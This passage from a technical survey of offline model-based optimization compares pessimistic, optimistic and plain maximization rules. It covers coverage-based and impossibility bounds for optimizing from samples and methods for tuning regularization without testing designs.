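where n_min is the number of measurements of the least-measured design and δ is a small number that depends on k and n_min. They also prove that no rule of any kind can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Judged by the worst case, pessimism, plain maximization and optimism are equally good.

In the table of losses for different κ, the losses 2b(x), b(x) + b(chosen) and 2b(chosen) all have the same maximum, twice the largest width. In the worst case, pessimism misses the best design because it is uncertain, while optimism chooses an uncertain design that turns out to be poor.

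Worst-case loss can even favor plain maximization. In the three-design example, the largest possible gap between the chosen design and the best of the three is 1.05 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.44 for C. Choosing C risks much less than choosing B, because C could score as high as 1.70 while B can't score above 0.94. Pessimism maximizes the score that the engineer is sure of, which suits someone who can build one robot and needs it to walk, but it doesn't minimize the loss from passing over a better design.

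Which rule does best on a particular problem depends on which designs the dataset covers. Xiao and colleagues find that pessimism does well if the data include many measurements of at least one good design. Optimism does well if the data cover all the bad designs thoroughly, because the good ones then stand out by being uncertain. The second condition is much harder to meet. Suppose a laboratory picks m of the k designs at random, measures them endlessly, and measures the others once. The bound on pessimism's loss is then smaller than the bound on optimism's with a probability of at least

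1 − 1 / (number of ways to pick m designs from k)

With two designs and m = 1, this is only 50%, but with ten designs and m = 5 it is 99.6%. The formula compares bounds, not actual losses. In simulations of actual losses, pessimism and optimism each did better on half of the two-design problems, and pessimism did better on nearly all problems with many designs.

But real datasets aren't random selections. The visible data for TF Bind 8 are the lower-scoring half of all possible sequences, so an optimist who picked any unseen sequence would do at least as well as the best visible one. This results from how the benchmark withholds data, and most design spaces are very different. On several Design-Bench tasks, designs drawn at random generally scored below the best one in the dataset, so optimism about unfamiliar designs is likely to lead to worse choices.

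Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which some other reasonable rule has a far smaller loss, and the ratio grows without limit as data accumulate. By then, however, both losses can be too small to matter in practice. For example, if two designs have true scores of 1 and 0, and each is measured 100 times with noise of standard deviation 1, picking the design with the higher average is wrong in fewer than one in a trillion datasets. A rule that picks the second design only when its average leads by more than 0.2 errs about 70,000 times less often here, but about 10,000 times more often if the true scores are swapped.

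*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) is compatible with this result, although its title suggests otherwise. It derives a bound for pessimism that adapts to the individual problem, and a lower bound of similar form. A bound can adapt in this way even if the rule does not match its best competitor on every problem.

### The sense in which pessimism is optimal

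Pessimism does perform better than plain maximization and optimism if losses count for more on problems where the data give a good estimate of the best design's score. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating that score when the best design is already known. For pessimism, this ratio is never more than a logarithmic factor. For plain maximization and optimism, it has no such limit. They can fail badly even when the data measure the best design well, because they can choose a poorly measured design instead.

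Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear models. They prove that for any algorithm there is a problem and a dataset on which

expected value of (loss / √(φ(x*)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x*))) ≥ c

where x* is the best design and c is a fixed positive number. Pessimism keeps the same ratio below 2β, so only the factor β and a constant separate it from the best possible rule. They call the policy it learns the "best effort" that the dataset allows. The paper by Xiao and colleagues challenges such claims of optimality, but the mathematics does not conflict, because both favorable results divide by the uncertainty at the best design. The disagreement is over whether that is the right yardstick.

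It is a sensible yardstick for offline MBO. A space of millions of designs nearly always contains some with very large widths, and plain maximization is likely to find them. Good designs close to the data can have small widths, so the pessimistic guarantee can be strong even when the largest width is very large. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, is that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there might be high.

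Theorists often express the same idea as coverage. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, distinguish between covering every policy and covering a single one. For a single target policy, they define coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often that combination appears in the data. The error in estimating the policy's value is proportional to

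√(coverage ratio / number of records)

If a policy always proposes the same design, and that design makes up 1% of the dataset, the ratio is 100. A dataset of 10,000 records is then about as informative as 100 records of that design alone. If the design never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite.

With linear features, the protein with both mutations has a finite ratio because its features are considered separately, whereas its ratio as a whole design was infinite. Jiang and Xie show that the data need only cover the policy's average feature vector. For a single design, the ratio becomes φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x), where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. Dividing this by the number of records gives the square of the linear width, apart from β and the regularization constant. The width at a comparison design therefore measures how well the data cover that design.

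### Bounds for structured designs

Kuba and colleagues apply coverage directly to design problems. For plain maximization of a surrogate with no built-in structure, they start from a standard bound, in which the loss is at most proportional to

(largest coverage ratio of any design) × √(ln(|F|/δ) / n)

Here |F| is the number of functions the surrogate could represent and n is the size of the dataset. Pessimism replaces the largest ratio among all designs with the ratio of the best design. This does not help if the dataset is sampled uniformly from the space. Each DNA sequence of eight letters then has a probability of 1/65,536, so every sequence, including the best, has a ratio of 65,536.

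Structure in the objective reduces the coverage ratio. If the objective is a sum of terms over cliques of interacting variables, the bound depends only on the coverage ratio of each clique. For uniformly sampled DNA, the ratio is 4 if each letter contributes separately and 4³ = 64 if the cliques have three letters. Structure therefore lets the data cover a design that they do not contain, whereas pessimism keeps poorly covered designs from misleading the search.

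The structured bound requires that the surrogate include the true terms, that the sizes of those terms be bounded, and that the correlation between the terms of different cliques over the dataset stay below some σ less than 1. The bound contains the factor √(1/(1 − σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.75, 10 at σ = 0.99, and infinite at σ = 1. For example, if two mutations always occur together in the dataset, no method can determine which of them raised the score.

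Kuba and colleagues ran a test on sums of products of neighbouring binary variables. As they added variables, the loss stayed near zero with a surrogate that had the right cliques, but grew steeply when they picked the best design in the dataset. Neither method used a pessimistic penalty.

Engineers rarely know the cliques in advance, so Kuba and colleagues also estimate them. After transforming the designs so that their variables follow a standard normal distribution, they average xᵢxⱼy over the dataset for each pair of variables. If the average is close to zero, they treat the pair as not interacting. They note that an average of zero may not prove that two variables act separately, and in fact it doesn't. For example, if the score is x₁x₂x₃, all three variables interact, but the average is zero for every pair. The method would then split the objective into separate terms, and the guarantee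 would no longer apply.

### A bound that depends on the target score

Generative methods can also have guarantees. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic designs. The analysis assumes a small set of measured designs and a much larger unmeasured set. The method fits a surrogate to the measured designs, uses it to label the rest, and trains the diffusion model to generate designs with a requested score. The engineer then requests a target score a.

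They bound the gap between a and the average true score of the generated designs. The gap has three parts:

- the surrogate's error on designs whose predicted score is a;
- the diffusion model's error in reproducing the distribution of such designs;
- the loss from generating unrealistic designs, such as proteins that do not fold.

(The printed bound adds the third part as a negative number, which would make unrealistic designs reduce the gap. It should be subtracted.)

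To analyze these errors, they assume that realistic designs are determined by d hidden variables, far fewer than the full description uses, and that the score is linear in those hidden variables. The surrogate's error then has nearly the same form as the linear width, averaged over the generated designs. It shrinks with the square root of the number of measured designs, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. The bound on the diffusion error shrinks much more slowly, with the sixth root of the number of unmeasured designs, so halving it takes 64 times as many of them.

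A higher target a pulls the generated designs further from typical data. In a special case where the spread of the hidden variables is known, the diffusion error grows in proportion to a while a is below d, and in proportion to a² above that. A quadratic gap eventually cancels any increase in the target. If the gap were 0.1a², for example, a target of 5 would guarantee an average true score of 2.5, but a target of 10 would guarantee only 0. Li and colleagues measure the loss against the target, so a small gap means the designs score about as well as requested, which may still be far below the best possible score. The gap depends on constants the engineer does not know, so the formula alone does not give the best target.

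## When no amount of caution is enough

The pessimistic guarantee depends on how well the data covers good designs. For some families of problems, no dataset of practical size covers the best designs well enough for any penalty strength, step count or confidence bound to make the search reliable. This is true even for some functions that a model can learn accurately and that an optimizer could easily maximize if it could test new designs.

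### Learning a function without learning its maximum

A class of functions is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a learner can use random examples to produce, with high probability, a model that makes small errors on new examples from the same source. The number of examples needed must be polynomial in the problem size n, such as n² or n³, rather than exponential, such as 2ⁿ. A variant called PMAC ("probably mostly approximately correct") learnability requires most predictions to be within a constant factor of the true score. For instance, 99% of predictions might have to lie between the true score and 1.1 times the true score.

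Both definitions test the model on the source that supplied its training data. If that source almost never produces the best designs, the model can be wrong about all of them and still pass.

Suppose an advertiser can buy space on 100 websites, chosen from ten groups of 100. Every website has 1,000 readers. In nine of the groups, all the websites share the same 1,000 readers, but in the tenth, the good group, each website has its own. The advertiser knows all of this except which group is good. Past campaigns used at most one website from each group, so a campaign on m websites always reached m thousand people.

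The rule "1,000 people per website" fits every past campaign exactly and would fit any new campaign of the same kind. It also predicts that any 100 websites will reach 100,000 people. The good group does reach 100,000, but any other group of 100 reaches only 1,000.

Pessimism picks ten websites from each group, which are certain to reach 10,000 people through the good group and 1,000 through each of the other nine, or 19,000 in total. No rule can do better on average over the ten possibilities, because on average a tenth of the chosen websites belong to the good group and contribute 10,000 people, and the other groups can add at most 9,000. The best possible rule therefore achieves 19% of the maximum. With 100 groups of 10,000 websites and space on 10,000 of them, it achieves 2%. Yet in the original problem, nine small tests, each using two websites from one group, would identify the good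 group.

### The impossibility theorems

In a coverage function, each item covers some elements, and a set's score is the total weight of the elements its items cover. One example is the number of people that a set of websites reaches. A greedy method that can query the score and adds the most useful item each time achieves at least 63% of the maximum for a given number of items. Coverage functions are also PMAC learnable from examples drawn from any distribution. But *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves that no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum from polynomially many samples, whatever their distribution. This holds even with unlimited computing time, and it applies to every form of regularization.

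For coverage functions with a polynomial number of elements, the best fraction that any algorithm can guarantee is at most

2^(−Ω(√log n))

where n is the number of items and Ω hides a constant factor. Qian and colleagues print this limit as 2^(−Ω(√n)), without the logarithm. With the hidden constant set to 1, a million items give a limit of about 0.05 under the original theorem and about 10⁻³⁰¹ under the misprint. The misprinted version can't be right, because Balkanski and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves roughly n^(−1/4) of the maximum for suitable samples, or about 0.03 for a million items. The correct limit falls slowly, but it eventually drops below any fixed fraction.

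Later theorems in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* and *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (both Balkanski and Singer, 2017) give similar results for minimizing submodular and convex functions, respectively. A function of sets is submodular if adding a new item to a set never increases the function's value more than adding it to a subset of that set.

| Problem | With queries to the true score | With polynomially many samples |
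|---|---|---|
| Maximize coverage with a fixed number of items | At least 63% of the maximum | No guaranteed fixed fraction |
| Minimize certain submodular functions with values from 0 to 1 | Exact minimum in polynomial time | No guarantee better than about 1/2 above the minimum |
| Minimize certain convex functions with values from 0 to 1 | As close to the minimum as required | No guarantee better than about 1/2 above the minimum |

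A trivial algorithm gets within 1/2 for the submodular functions, so the samples are almost useless for finding the minimum. The convex result is perhaps more surprising, because every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, and gradient descent on the true function would find it. Learning these convex functions takes a number of samples proportional to the number of variables, but minimizing them takes exponentially many. Balkanski and Singer also prove strong lower bounds for functions that are strongly convex or have bounded slopes, so assuming either property doesn't remove the difficulty.

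### How the samples hide the answer

All three proofs divide the items or variables into parts and make the optimum depend on a part that the samples can't identify. Most of the function's values depend very little on that part, so a model can predict nearly all of them well.

In the advertising example, the good group was hidden only because no past campaign included two websites from the same group. The coverage theorem holds for every distribution of samples, so its construction has to hide the good group in sets of every size.

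For small sets, the proof first fixes the distribution of samples and then assigns items to groups at random. The distribution therefore can't favor any group, and a small set is very unlikely to contain more than log log n items from any one group (fewer than five for a million items). Balkanski and colleagues design the overlaps so that good and bad groups have exactly the same value up to that number of items. Beyond it, the good group's value keeps rising while a bad group's levels off.

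Large sets would reveal which group is good, so the construction adds masking items, which cover the same elements as the groups do. A large random set contains enough masking items to cover everything, so its score is the same whichever group is good. A set of the permitted size can't score well with masking items alone, because it holds too few to cover more than a small fraction of the elements. The learner may work out which items belong together, but it can't tell from the samples which group is good.

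These are worst-case results. For any way of collecting samples and any algorithm, the class contains some function that the algorithm optimizes poorly. The results don't show that a particular protein or robot task is equally hard, and some classes of function are easy to optimize from samples. For example, if every item adds a fixed amount to the score and the samples include items independently, the engineer can get nearly the maximum score by comparing the average score of sets with and without each item, then choosing the items with the largest differences.

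Between the easy and impossible cases, the guarantee depends on the curvature c, the largest proportion by which an item's contribution can shrink when other items are present. For monotone submodular functions, where adding an item never lowers the score, the method achieves about (1 − c)² of the maximum. That is 64% if contributions can shrink by a fifth and 25% if they can halve. In the advertising example, a website adds nothing once another from a bad group is in the set, so c = 1 and the guarantee is zero.

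Richer measurements can also restore a guarantee. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions*, assume that each sample lists the elements covered instead of only counting them. The advertiser could then identify the bad groups, because the same readers would keep appearing for different websites in a group. With such samples, an algorithm can guarantee half the maximum, or about 32% if it must also run efficiently. This requires that no sample be larger than the permitted solution, that every item appear often enough, and that the presence of some items not make others more likely. If any of these conditions fails, there are distributions for which no algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the maximum. Qian and colleagues object that engineers often have only the scores. Where a laboratory can record more, such as which part of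 a molecule binds, doing so may help more than a better penalty.

### A bound based on distance from the data

The theorems don't give an engineer a way to measure how hard a particular dataset is. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, by Lyu, Tan and colleagues, proposes a measure based on distance. It calls a design near-optimal if its true score is within ε of the best. The surrogate's ranking error is the probability that it fails to rank a random near-optimal design above a random worse one.

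Ranking error can be a better guide to optimization than prediction error. A surrogate that overestimates every design's score by 100 still ranks the designs correctly. Another that predicts 0.88 and 0.89 for designs with true scores of 0.90 and 0.88 has small errors but ranks the worse design first.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the paper's bound is

ranking error ≤ E + 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) + L × (distance + C + W)

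The terms are:

- E, the surrogate's ranking error on pairs of designs from the dataset;
- R, the complexity of the surrogate family, measured by how well it can fit random labels;
- the square-root term, which allows for a finite dataset of m designs and equals 0.04 for 10,000 designs and δ = 0.05;
- L, a limit on how quickly a smoothed version of the ranking loss changes as designs move;
- distance, the average straight-line distance from near-optimal designs to the nearest point in the region that the training data occupy;
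- C, an allowance for the spread of the data within that region;
- W, the average distance by which the lower-ranked designs in the training pairs would have to move to match the distribution of all worse designs.

More data and better training reduce only the first part of the bound. If the near-optimal designs are far from the data, the last part stays large.

The bound can be too loose to be informative. The appendix describes C as "typically small in practice", but the proof sets it to the diameter of the data region. For 60 variables that each range from 0 to 1, the diameter can be 7.7. The bound then exceeds 1 whenever L is above 0.13, so it doesn't constrain the probability, even if all the near-optimal designs lie inside the data region.

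This is an upper bound, so when it is large, the ranking error can be large but need not be. Suppose the true score is f(x) = x for x from 0 to 10 and all the data lie between 0 and 0.1. The near-optimal designs are almost 10 away from the data, but a straight-line surrogate still ranks every pair correctly.

Proving impossibility takes a lower bound, which usually comes from two objectives that fit the same data but have different best designs. The earlier curves x − 0.25x² and x − 0.025x², which peak at x = 2 and x = 20, are an example. If noise completely hides the difference between them, any single choice of x falls at least about 4.7 points short of the maximum on one of them, and the best compromise is about x = 6.3. The coverage theorem uses the same reasoning with many more alternatives.

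The paper makes two claims that its bound does not prove. The abstract describes a regime in which "no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation", and a remark after the bound states that ranking error remains large unless the near-optimal designs are close to the data. A method that returns the best measured design avoids extrapolation, but it also gives no improvement. The paper's discussion makes weaker claims and leaves conservative strategies, including declining to propose a design, to future work.

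### The Branin test

Lyu and colleagues tested their ideas on the inverted Branin function, which has three equally good peaks. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs by ordinary regression, by an existing ranking method called RaM, and by their own method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR). DAR trains mostly on pairs with one design from the top fifth of the dataset and one from the rest, because telling these groups apart is what matters for optimization.

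The regression surrogate flattened the landscape and missed one of the three peaks, while DAR recovered all of them. A further test measured how often each surrogate misranked the top 5% of designs against worse designs within a distance d of the data. The error rose with d for every method, and DAR's was the lowest throughout.

They present this rise as confirmation of the limit set by distance, but the test varies a different distance from the one the bound emphasizes. As d grows, the comparison includes worse designs from further away, while the near-optimal designs stay where they are. The result shows the familiar problem that surrogates increasingly overrate poor designs far from the data. Researchers could test the effect of moving the near-optimal designs away by withholding more of the best data, for example by training on the worst 60%, then 40%, then 20%. DAR's recovery of all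 three peaks also shows that a surrogate can sometimes find the best designs even when the dataset lacks them.

The paper's claim that ranking has strictly better guarantees than regression is also weaker than it sounds. The regression bound contains a factor of 8/γ², where γ is the smallest gap in true score between a near-optimal design and a worse one. For a continuous score, designs just above and just below the near-optimal threshold have almost equal scores, so γ is usually zero and the bound is infinite. An infinite upper bound doesn't show that regression performs badly, so the experiments are better evidence for ranking than this comparison is.

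### Accuracy only where the search goes

One way to avoid the impossibility results is to require a very accurate surrogate. Balkanski and colleagues show that if a surrogate for a monotone submodular function is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the true value everywhere, greedy search on the surrogate achieves about 63% of the function's maximum. But accuracy everywhere isn't always necessary. When a set's score is the score of its best item, samples can be enough to optimize the function even though they aren't enough to recover it.

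Qian and colleagues require the surrogate to be accurate only at the designs that an optimizer evaluates while running on it. In their main definition, the prediction at each of these designs must be within a proportion β of the true score. For gradient methods, the surrogate's gradient must instead be within ζ of the true gradient wherever the method uses it. They call this algorithm-dependent learnability, because a surrogate may be adequate for one optimizer but not another.

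The saving can be enormous. A greedy search for 100 items out of 1,000 evaluates 95,050 sets, while the number of possible sets of 100 is about 10¹⁴⁰. However, the predictions on those sets must be very accurate, because errors accumulate as the search adds items. The formula for monotone submodular functions gives these guaranteed fractions of the maximum:

| Error β along the path | Choosing 10 items | Choosing 100 items |
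|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The second setting is submodular maximization without a size limit, where adding an item may lower the score. Local search, which adds or removes one item at a time, is guaranteed to reach at least about a third of the maximum when the predictions are exact. With 100 items and prediction errors of 1%, the guarantee falls to about 14% of the maximum.

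The third is convex minimization by gradient descent. If the permitted region has diameter D and the true slope never exceeds G, then after T steps the average of the visited designs is at most

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

above the minimum. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. With D = 10, G = 1 and ζ = 0.05, 10,000 steps give a bound of about 0.61, of which 0.50 comes from the gradient error.

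These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems, because for the hard families no learner can reliably produce a surrogate that meets the condition. In the advertising example, the surrogate fits every past campaign but fails on the path: when the search fills its 100 places from one bad group, the surrogate predicts 100,000 readers and the campaign gets 1,000.

### Checking the path in advance

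An engineer can't confirm the condition before testing designs. Searching on a trained surrogate requires no experiments, and software can record every design the search visits. But checking the condition means comparing the surrogate's predictions at those designs with their true scores, which the engineer doesn't have. Retraining the surrogate to be more accurate along the recorded path may also change the path of the next search.

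The data can sometimes show that the condition fails. If the path passes through measured designs and the predictions there are wrong by more than β, the surrogate is unsuitable. The same is true if it predicts an impossible value, such as a classification accuracy well above 100%. Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the condition holds on the unmeasured parts of the path, where any improvement has to come from.

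Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their theory and their practical method is "motivational rather than a formal implication". The method, uncertainty-aware gradient-guided trajectory learning (UGTL), builds artificial search paths from measured designs. Each path starts from a low-scoring design and moves through nearby designs whose scores are close to or above the best so far. UGTL favours moves along the average gradient of ten surrogates, but follows that gradient less closely where the surrogates disagree. A diffusion model then learns from the half of the paths that improve most and generates new paths towards a higher target score.

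UGTL had the best average rank, 3.1 among 25 methods, on five Design-Bench tasks. Conservative objective models averaged 10.3 and plain gradient ascent 12.0. The comparison omits DAR, which has some of the same developers as UGTL. In its own paper, DAR had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods on the same tasks. The table gives the best score among 128 proposals for each.

| Task | Best visible design | DAR | UGTL |
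|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.941 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.884 | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.506 | 0.535 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.988 | 0.956 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.686 | 0.674 |

DAR scores higher on three tasks and UGTL on two, but only the difference on TF Bind 8 clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Both methods beat the best visible design on every task, so these datasets contain usable information about better designs, unlike the samples in the impossibility proofs.

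A more controlled experiment suggests that UGTL's paths contribute to its results. Qian and colleagues took three older methods that also learn from paths and changed only how they build them, using UGTL's approach instead. Scores improved in 13 of 15 combinations of method and task. Qian and colleagues did not measure how accurate the surrogates were along the paths, so the experiment supports UGTL's way of building paths but does not test the condition that inspired it.

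## Choosing the regularization without testing any design

An engineer has to set the threshold in conservative objective models (COMs), the number of ascent steps or the multiplier on a confidence width before anyone tests a design. For ordinary prediction tasks, engineers hold out part of the dataset from training and pick the setting whose model predicts it best. But held-out designs come from the same region as the training designs, so they provide little information about how far a search can safely go.

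In the straight-line COMs example, the data lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true function could be x − 0.25x² or x − 0.025x².

| Penalty weight α | Held-out squared error | Chosen design | Score if f = x − 0.25x² | Score if f = x − 0.025x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 10 | −15 | 7.5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0112 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.0013 | 0.0121 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
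| 0.003 | 0.0127 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.033 | 0.0133 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The held-out errors for the two functions differ by about a millionth, but the best α is 0.0013 for the first function and 0 for the second. Held-out error is lowest at α = 0 in both cases, because any penalty worsens the fit. If the penalty applies only to the search and not to the surrogate, held-out error is the same at every strength, so it can't be used to choose one.

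More data of the same kind would hardly help. Separating the two curvatures by three standard errors would take about 200,000 measurements between −0.1 and 0.1, even if the engineer already knew that the function was quadratic. If the function were straight in this range and bent only beyond x = 0.1, no number of these measurements would reveal the bend.

If two objectives produce the same dataset, any rule that uses only the dataset will choose the same regularization setting for both, even if they need very different ones. An offline rule can therefore work only if it assumes something about how scores behave beyond the data, and proposed rules differ mainly in what they assume.

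### What counts as offline tuning

Trabucco and colleagues state a formal condition for Design-Bench. Let H be the chosen settings, D the dataset and M the value of the performance metric, which comes from the ground truth. Tuning is offline if H is conditionally independent of M given D:

P(H | D, M) = P(H | D)

The condition means that someone who has the dataset would learn nothing more about which settings the developer chose from seeing the designs' true scores. Choosing settings by validation loss meets this condition, but a grid search on ground-truth scores does not.

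Published results often break it in a milder way, by using the ground truth to pick one setting for all tasks. *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2022) introduced invariant objective models (IOM) together with an offline tuning procedure. For the main comparison with other methods, however, Qi and colleagues chose a single penalty weight using ground-truth scores, and they note that earlier papers did the same. Dao and colleagues likewise used the ground truth to look for settings of their sensitivity penalty that worked across tasks.

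Sharing one weight across tasks limits how much the developer can gain from the ground truth. With seven candidate weights and four tasks, it reduces the number of possible choices from 7⁴ = 2,401 to seven. The shared choice still depends on M, so the scores may be somewhat too high. But an engineer who applies the published weight to a new task satisfies the condition, because the weight was chosen without using that task's ground truth.

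### One setting for every task

Using a fixed setting assumes that tasks need about the same amount of caution once their scores and variables are on a common scale. COMs use one threshold τ for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones, which depends on this assumption. The two curves in the table have the same scale within the data but need different weights, so rescaling alone can't guarantee that the assumption holds.

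A fixed setting sometimes works because its exact value barely matters. Dao and colleagues varied the weight λ on their sensitivity penalty over a thousandfold range, searching with plain gradient ascent. The table shows the best score among 128 proposals.

| λ | Ant Morphology | TF Bind 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.299 | 0.980 |
| 0.0001 | 0.295 | 0.976 |
| 0.001 | 0.314 | 0.986 |
| 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.967 |
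| 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.968 |

The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so λ = 0.001 is a reasonable default but not clearly the best value. The scores at 0.001 match the paper's main results, so this test used the ground truth. Fixed weights were riskier in the critic experiments by Yao and colleagues, where even the best weight did badly on two of eight tasks.

### The strongest penalty that still fits the data

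For COMs, Trabucco and colleagues recommend the strongest penalty that still lets the surrogate predict held-out data well. They observe that too much conservatism makes the surrogate fit the dataset poorly, so a rise in validation error can serve as a warning. In practice they set τ to the same two values as before, so the recommendation is more an explanation than a procedure they tested.

The rule needs a tolerance, and in the straight-line example the result depends heavily on it. If the engineer accepts a 10% rise in held-out error, the strongest permitted penalty leads to x = 4.5, which scores −0.6 on the first curve. Accepting 20% leads to x = 2.25, which scores 0.98. The result also depends on the measurement noise. If the noise doubles and the true function stays the same, even a completely flat surrogate raises the error by less than 10%, so the rule would permit a penalty that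 stops the search from moving.

A good setting may also worsen the fit. Qi and colleagues compared COMs and IOM, each at its best setting, and found that COMs fitted the training data less well than IOM on Ant Morphology and Hopper Controller. In the straight-line example, the best α raises the error by 21%, so an engineer who insisted on leaving the fit intact would have rejected it.

For methods based on generative models, Trabucco and colleagues suggest similar checks of whether the surrogate's rank correlation on held-out data stays above a level such as 0.9, and whether the generative model still assigns a high likelihood to held-out designs. These checks can detect a model that has failed to learn the dataset, but not one that, like the straight line, has learned it well and is wrong elsewhere.

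A more demanding check is to hold back the highest-scoring part of the visible data and train on the rest, so that validation involves some extrapolation. Suppose the data cover x from 0 to 1 with little noise, and the engineer fits a straight line to the half below 0.5. At x = 1, the line overestimates the score by 0.135 if the true function is x − 0.25x², and by 0.0135 if it is x − 0.025x². The engineer can therefore distinguish the two curves and choose the penalty accordingly. The check is reliable only if the score keeps bending beyond the data as it does within them, and it removes the designs that are most useful for training. Dao and colleagues also measured surrogate error on higher-scoring designs, but they used withheld designs that an engineer wouldn't have.

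### Filtering by invariance, then by fit

IOM was designed with tuning in mind. Its surrogate has two parts: one turns a design into a list of 128 numbers, called a representation, and the other predicts the score from that list. Training minimizes

squared error + λ × discrepancy

where the discrepancy measures how different the representations of optimized designs are from those of dataset designs. If the optimized designs go far from the data, training can reduce the discrepancy by discarding whatever information sets them apart. The surrogate then predicts roughly the average dataset score for them, and the search has no reason to go there.

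To measure the discrepancy, Qi and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that tries to output 1 for dataset designs and 0 for optimized ones. If the representations are indistinguishable, its best output is 0.5 for every design, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The tuning procedure uses this value:

1. Train IOM with λ at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, keeping 30% of the data for validation.
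2. Keep the three runs whose discriminator error is closest to 0.25.
3. Among those three, choose the run with the lowest validation error.
4. Within that run, use the training epoch with the lowest validation error.

The last step, stopping the training early, also keeps the designs from moving further, because IOM alternates one step of training with one step of gradient ascent on the designs.

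A larger λ usually makes the representations more alike and the fit worse, so the filter in step 2 tends to keep the strongest penalties, and the validation error in step 3 tends to select the weakest of those. If both trends held without exception, the filter would keep 5, 10 and 100, and the procedure would choose λ = 5 on every task. Adding 1,000 to the list of candidates would change the choice to 10. Real training runs are less regular, so the data have some influence, but part of the caution comes from the list itself. Qi and colleagues report that results did not depend much on what fraction of runs passed the filter.

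They justify the procedure with a lower bound on the average true score of the optimized designs:

true average ≥ predicted average + (true − predicted average over the data) − C × discrepancy − fixed errors

A good fit makes the second term small, and the filter controls the third. However, the fixed errors must be large for the bound to hold in general. Suppose the representation discards all information, so that the discrepancy is zero and every prediction equals the dataset average. Under the bound, the average true score of any set of designs, however bad, could then fall below the dataset average by at most the fixed errors. Those errors don't shrink as the dataset grows. The procedure also ignores the predicted average, although a higher value would raise the bound. The theory therefore explains why invariance and fit are both desirable, but it doesn't show that combining them this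 way finds the best λ.

The experimental test is more informative. On four continuous Design-Bench tasks, Qi and colleagues compared the designs from offline tuning with those from tuning on ground-truth scores, and measured the relative drop in performance. They tried these offline strategies:

- for IOM, the full procedure, validation error alone, invariance alone, and the full procedure without its choice of epoch;
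- for COMs, validation error alone, the conservative penalty alone, and the two in sequence;
- for plain gradient ascent, validation error.

Every strategy did worse than ground-truth tuning, and the full IOM procedure lost the least. Qi and colleagues show the losses in a chart without giving numbers. They describe the IOM procedure as comparable to ground-truth tuning, and the losses for COMs and gradient ascent as significant. COMs did worse than with ground-truth tuning even when given a two-step procedure modelled on IOM's, so a method's best possible score can be a poor guide to what it achieves when nobody can check its designs.

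The comparison favored the offline procedure in one respect, because it could choose a different λ for each task, while ground-truth tuning had to use one setting for all four. Compared with the best setting on each task, the loss from tuning offline would be at least as large. Four tasks is also a small sample, given that the developers worked on the method and the tuning procedure together.

### Estimating the scores of proposed designs

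Other procedures estimate how good the proposed designs are and choose the setting with the best estimate. *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search* estimates a new design's score from similar designs in the dataset. The method learns its search policy from sequences of designs drawn from the top p% of the data. There are 32 combinations of settings to choose from, with p equal to 10, 20, 30 or 40 and the number of training epochs ranging from 50 to 400 in steps of 50.

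To compare the combinations, the procedure first trains an embedding, which places each design at a point so that designs with similar prospects lie close together. It trains the embedding on 20,000 random sequences of 50 dataset designs, by predicting how scores will change over the following steps. It then places each proposed design in the embedding and estimates its score from those of the nearest dataset designs. Finally, it chooses the combination whose proposals have the best estimates.

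An average of measured scores can't exceed the best measured score. In the one-variable example, the nearest neighbours of x = 2 and x = 10 are the same few designs near 0.1, so both would get an estimate of about 0.1, although their true scores on the first curve are 1 and −15. A learned embedding may arrange designs more usefully than straight-line distance does, but the same limit applies. The procedure can reject settings whose proposals resemble poor designs, but it can't distinguish a real improvement from an overestimate when both resemble the best designs in the dataset.

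In the main experiments, the chosen p did better than training on the whole dataset on all four tasks tested. The score rose from 0.890 to 0.949 on Ant Morphology and from 0.533 to 0.563 on Superconductor, though the Superconductor gain is within the variation between runs. This supports learning from the better designs, but a fixed p of 20 might have done as well. The main experiments don't compare the chosen settings with the best ones according to the ground truth, and the paper calls the choice of settings "an open and important research challenge".

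Dao and colleagues generated designs by plain gradient ascent at each setting of their sensitivity penalty, then scored them with a second surrogate, trained by COMs on the same dataset. Based on these scores, they chose a sensitivity threshold of 0.1, 100 random changes to the network per training step, and the same range for those changes as they had chosen using the ground truth.

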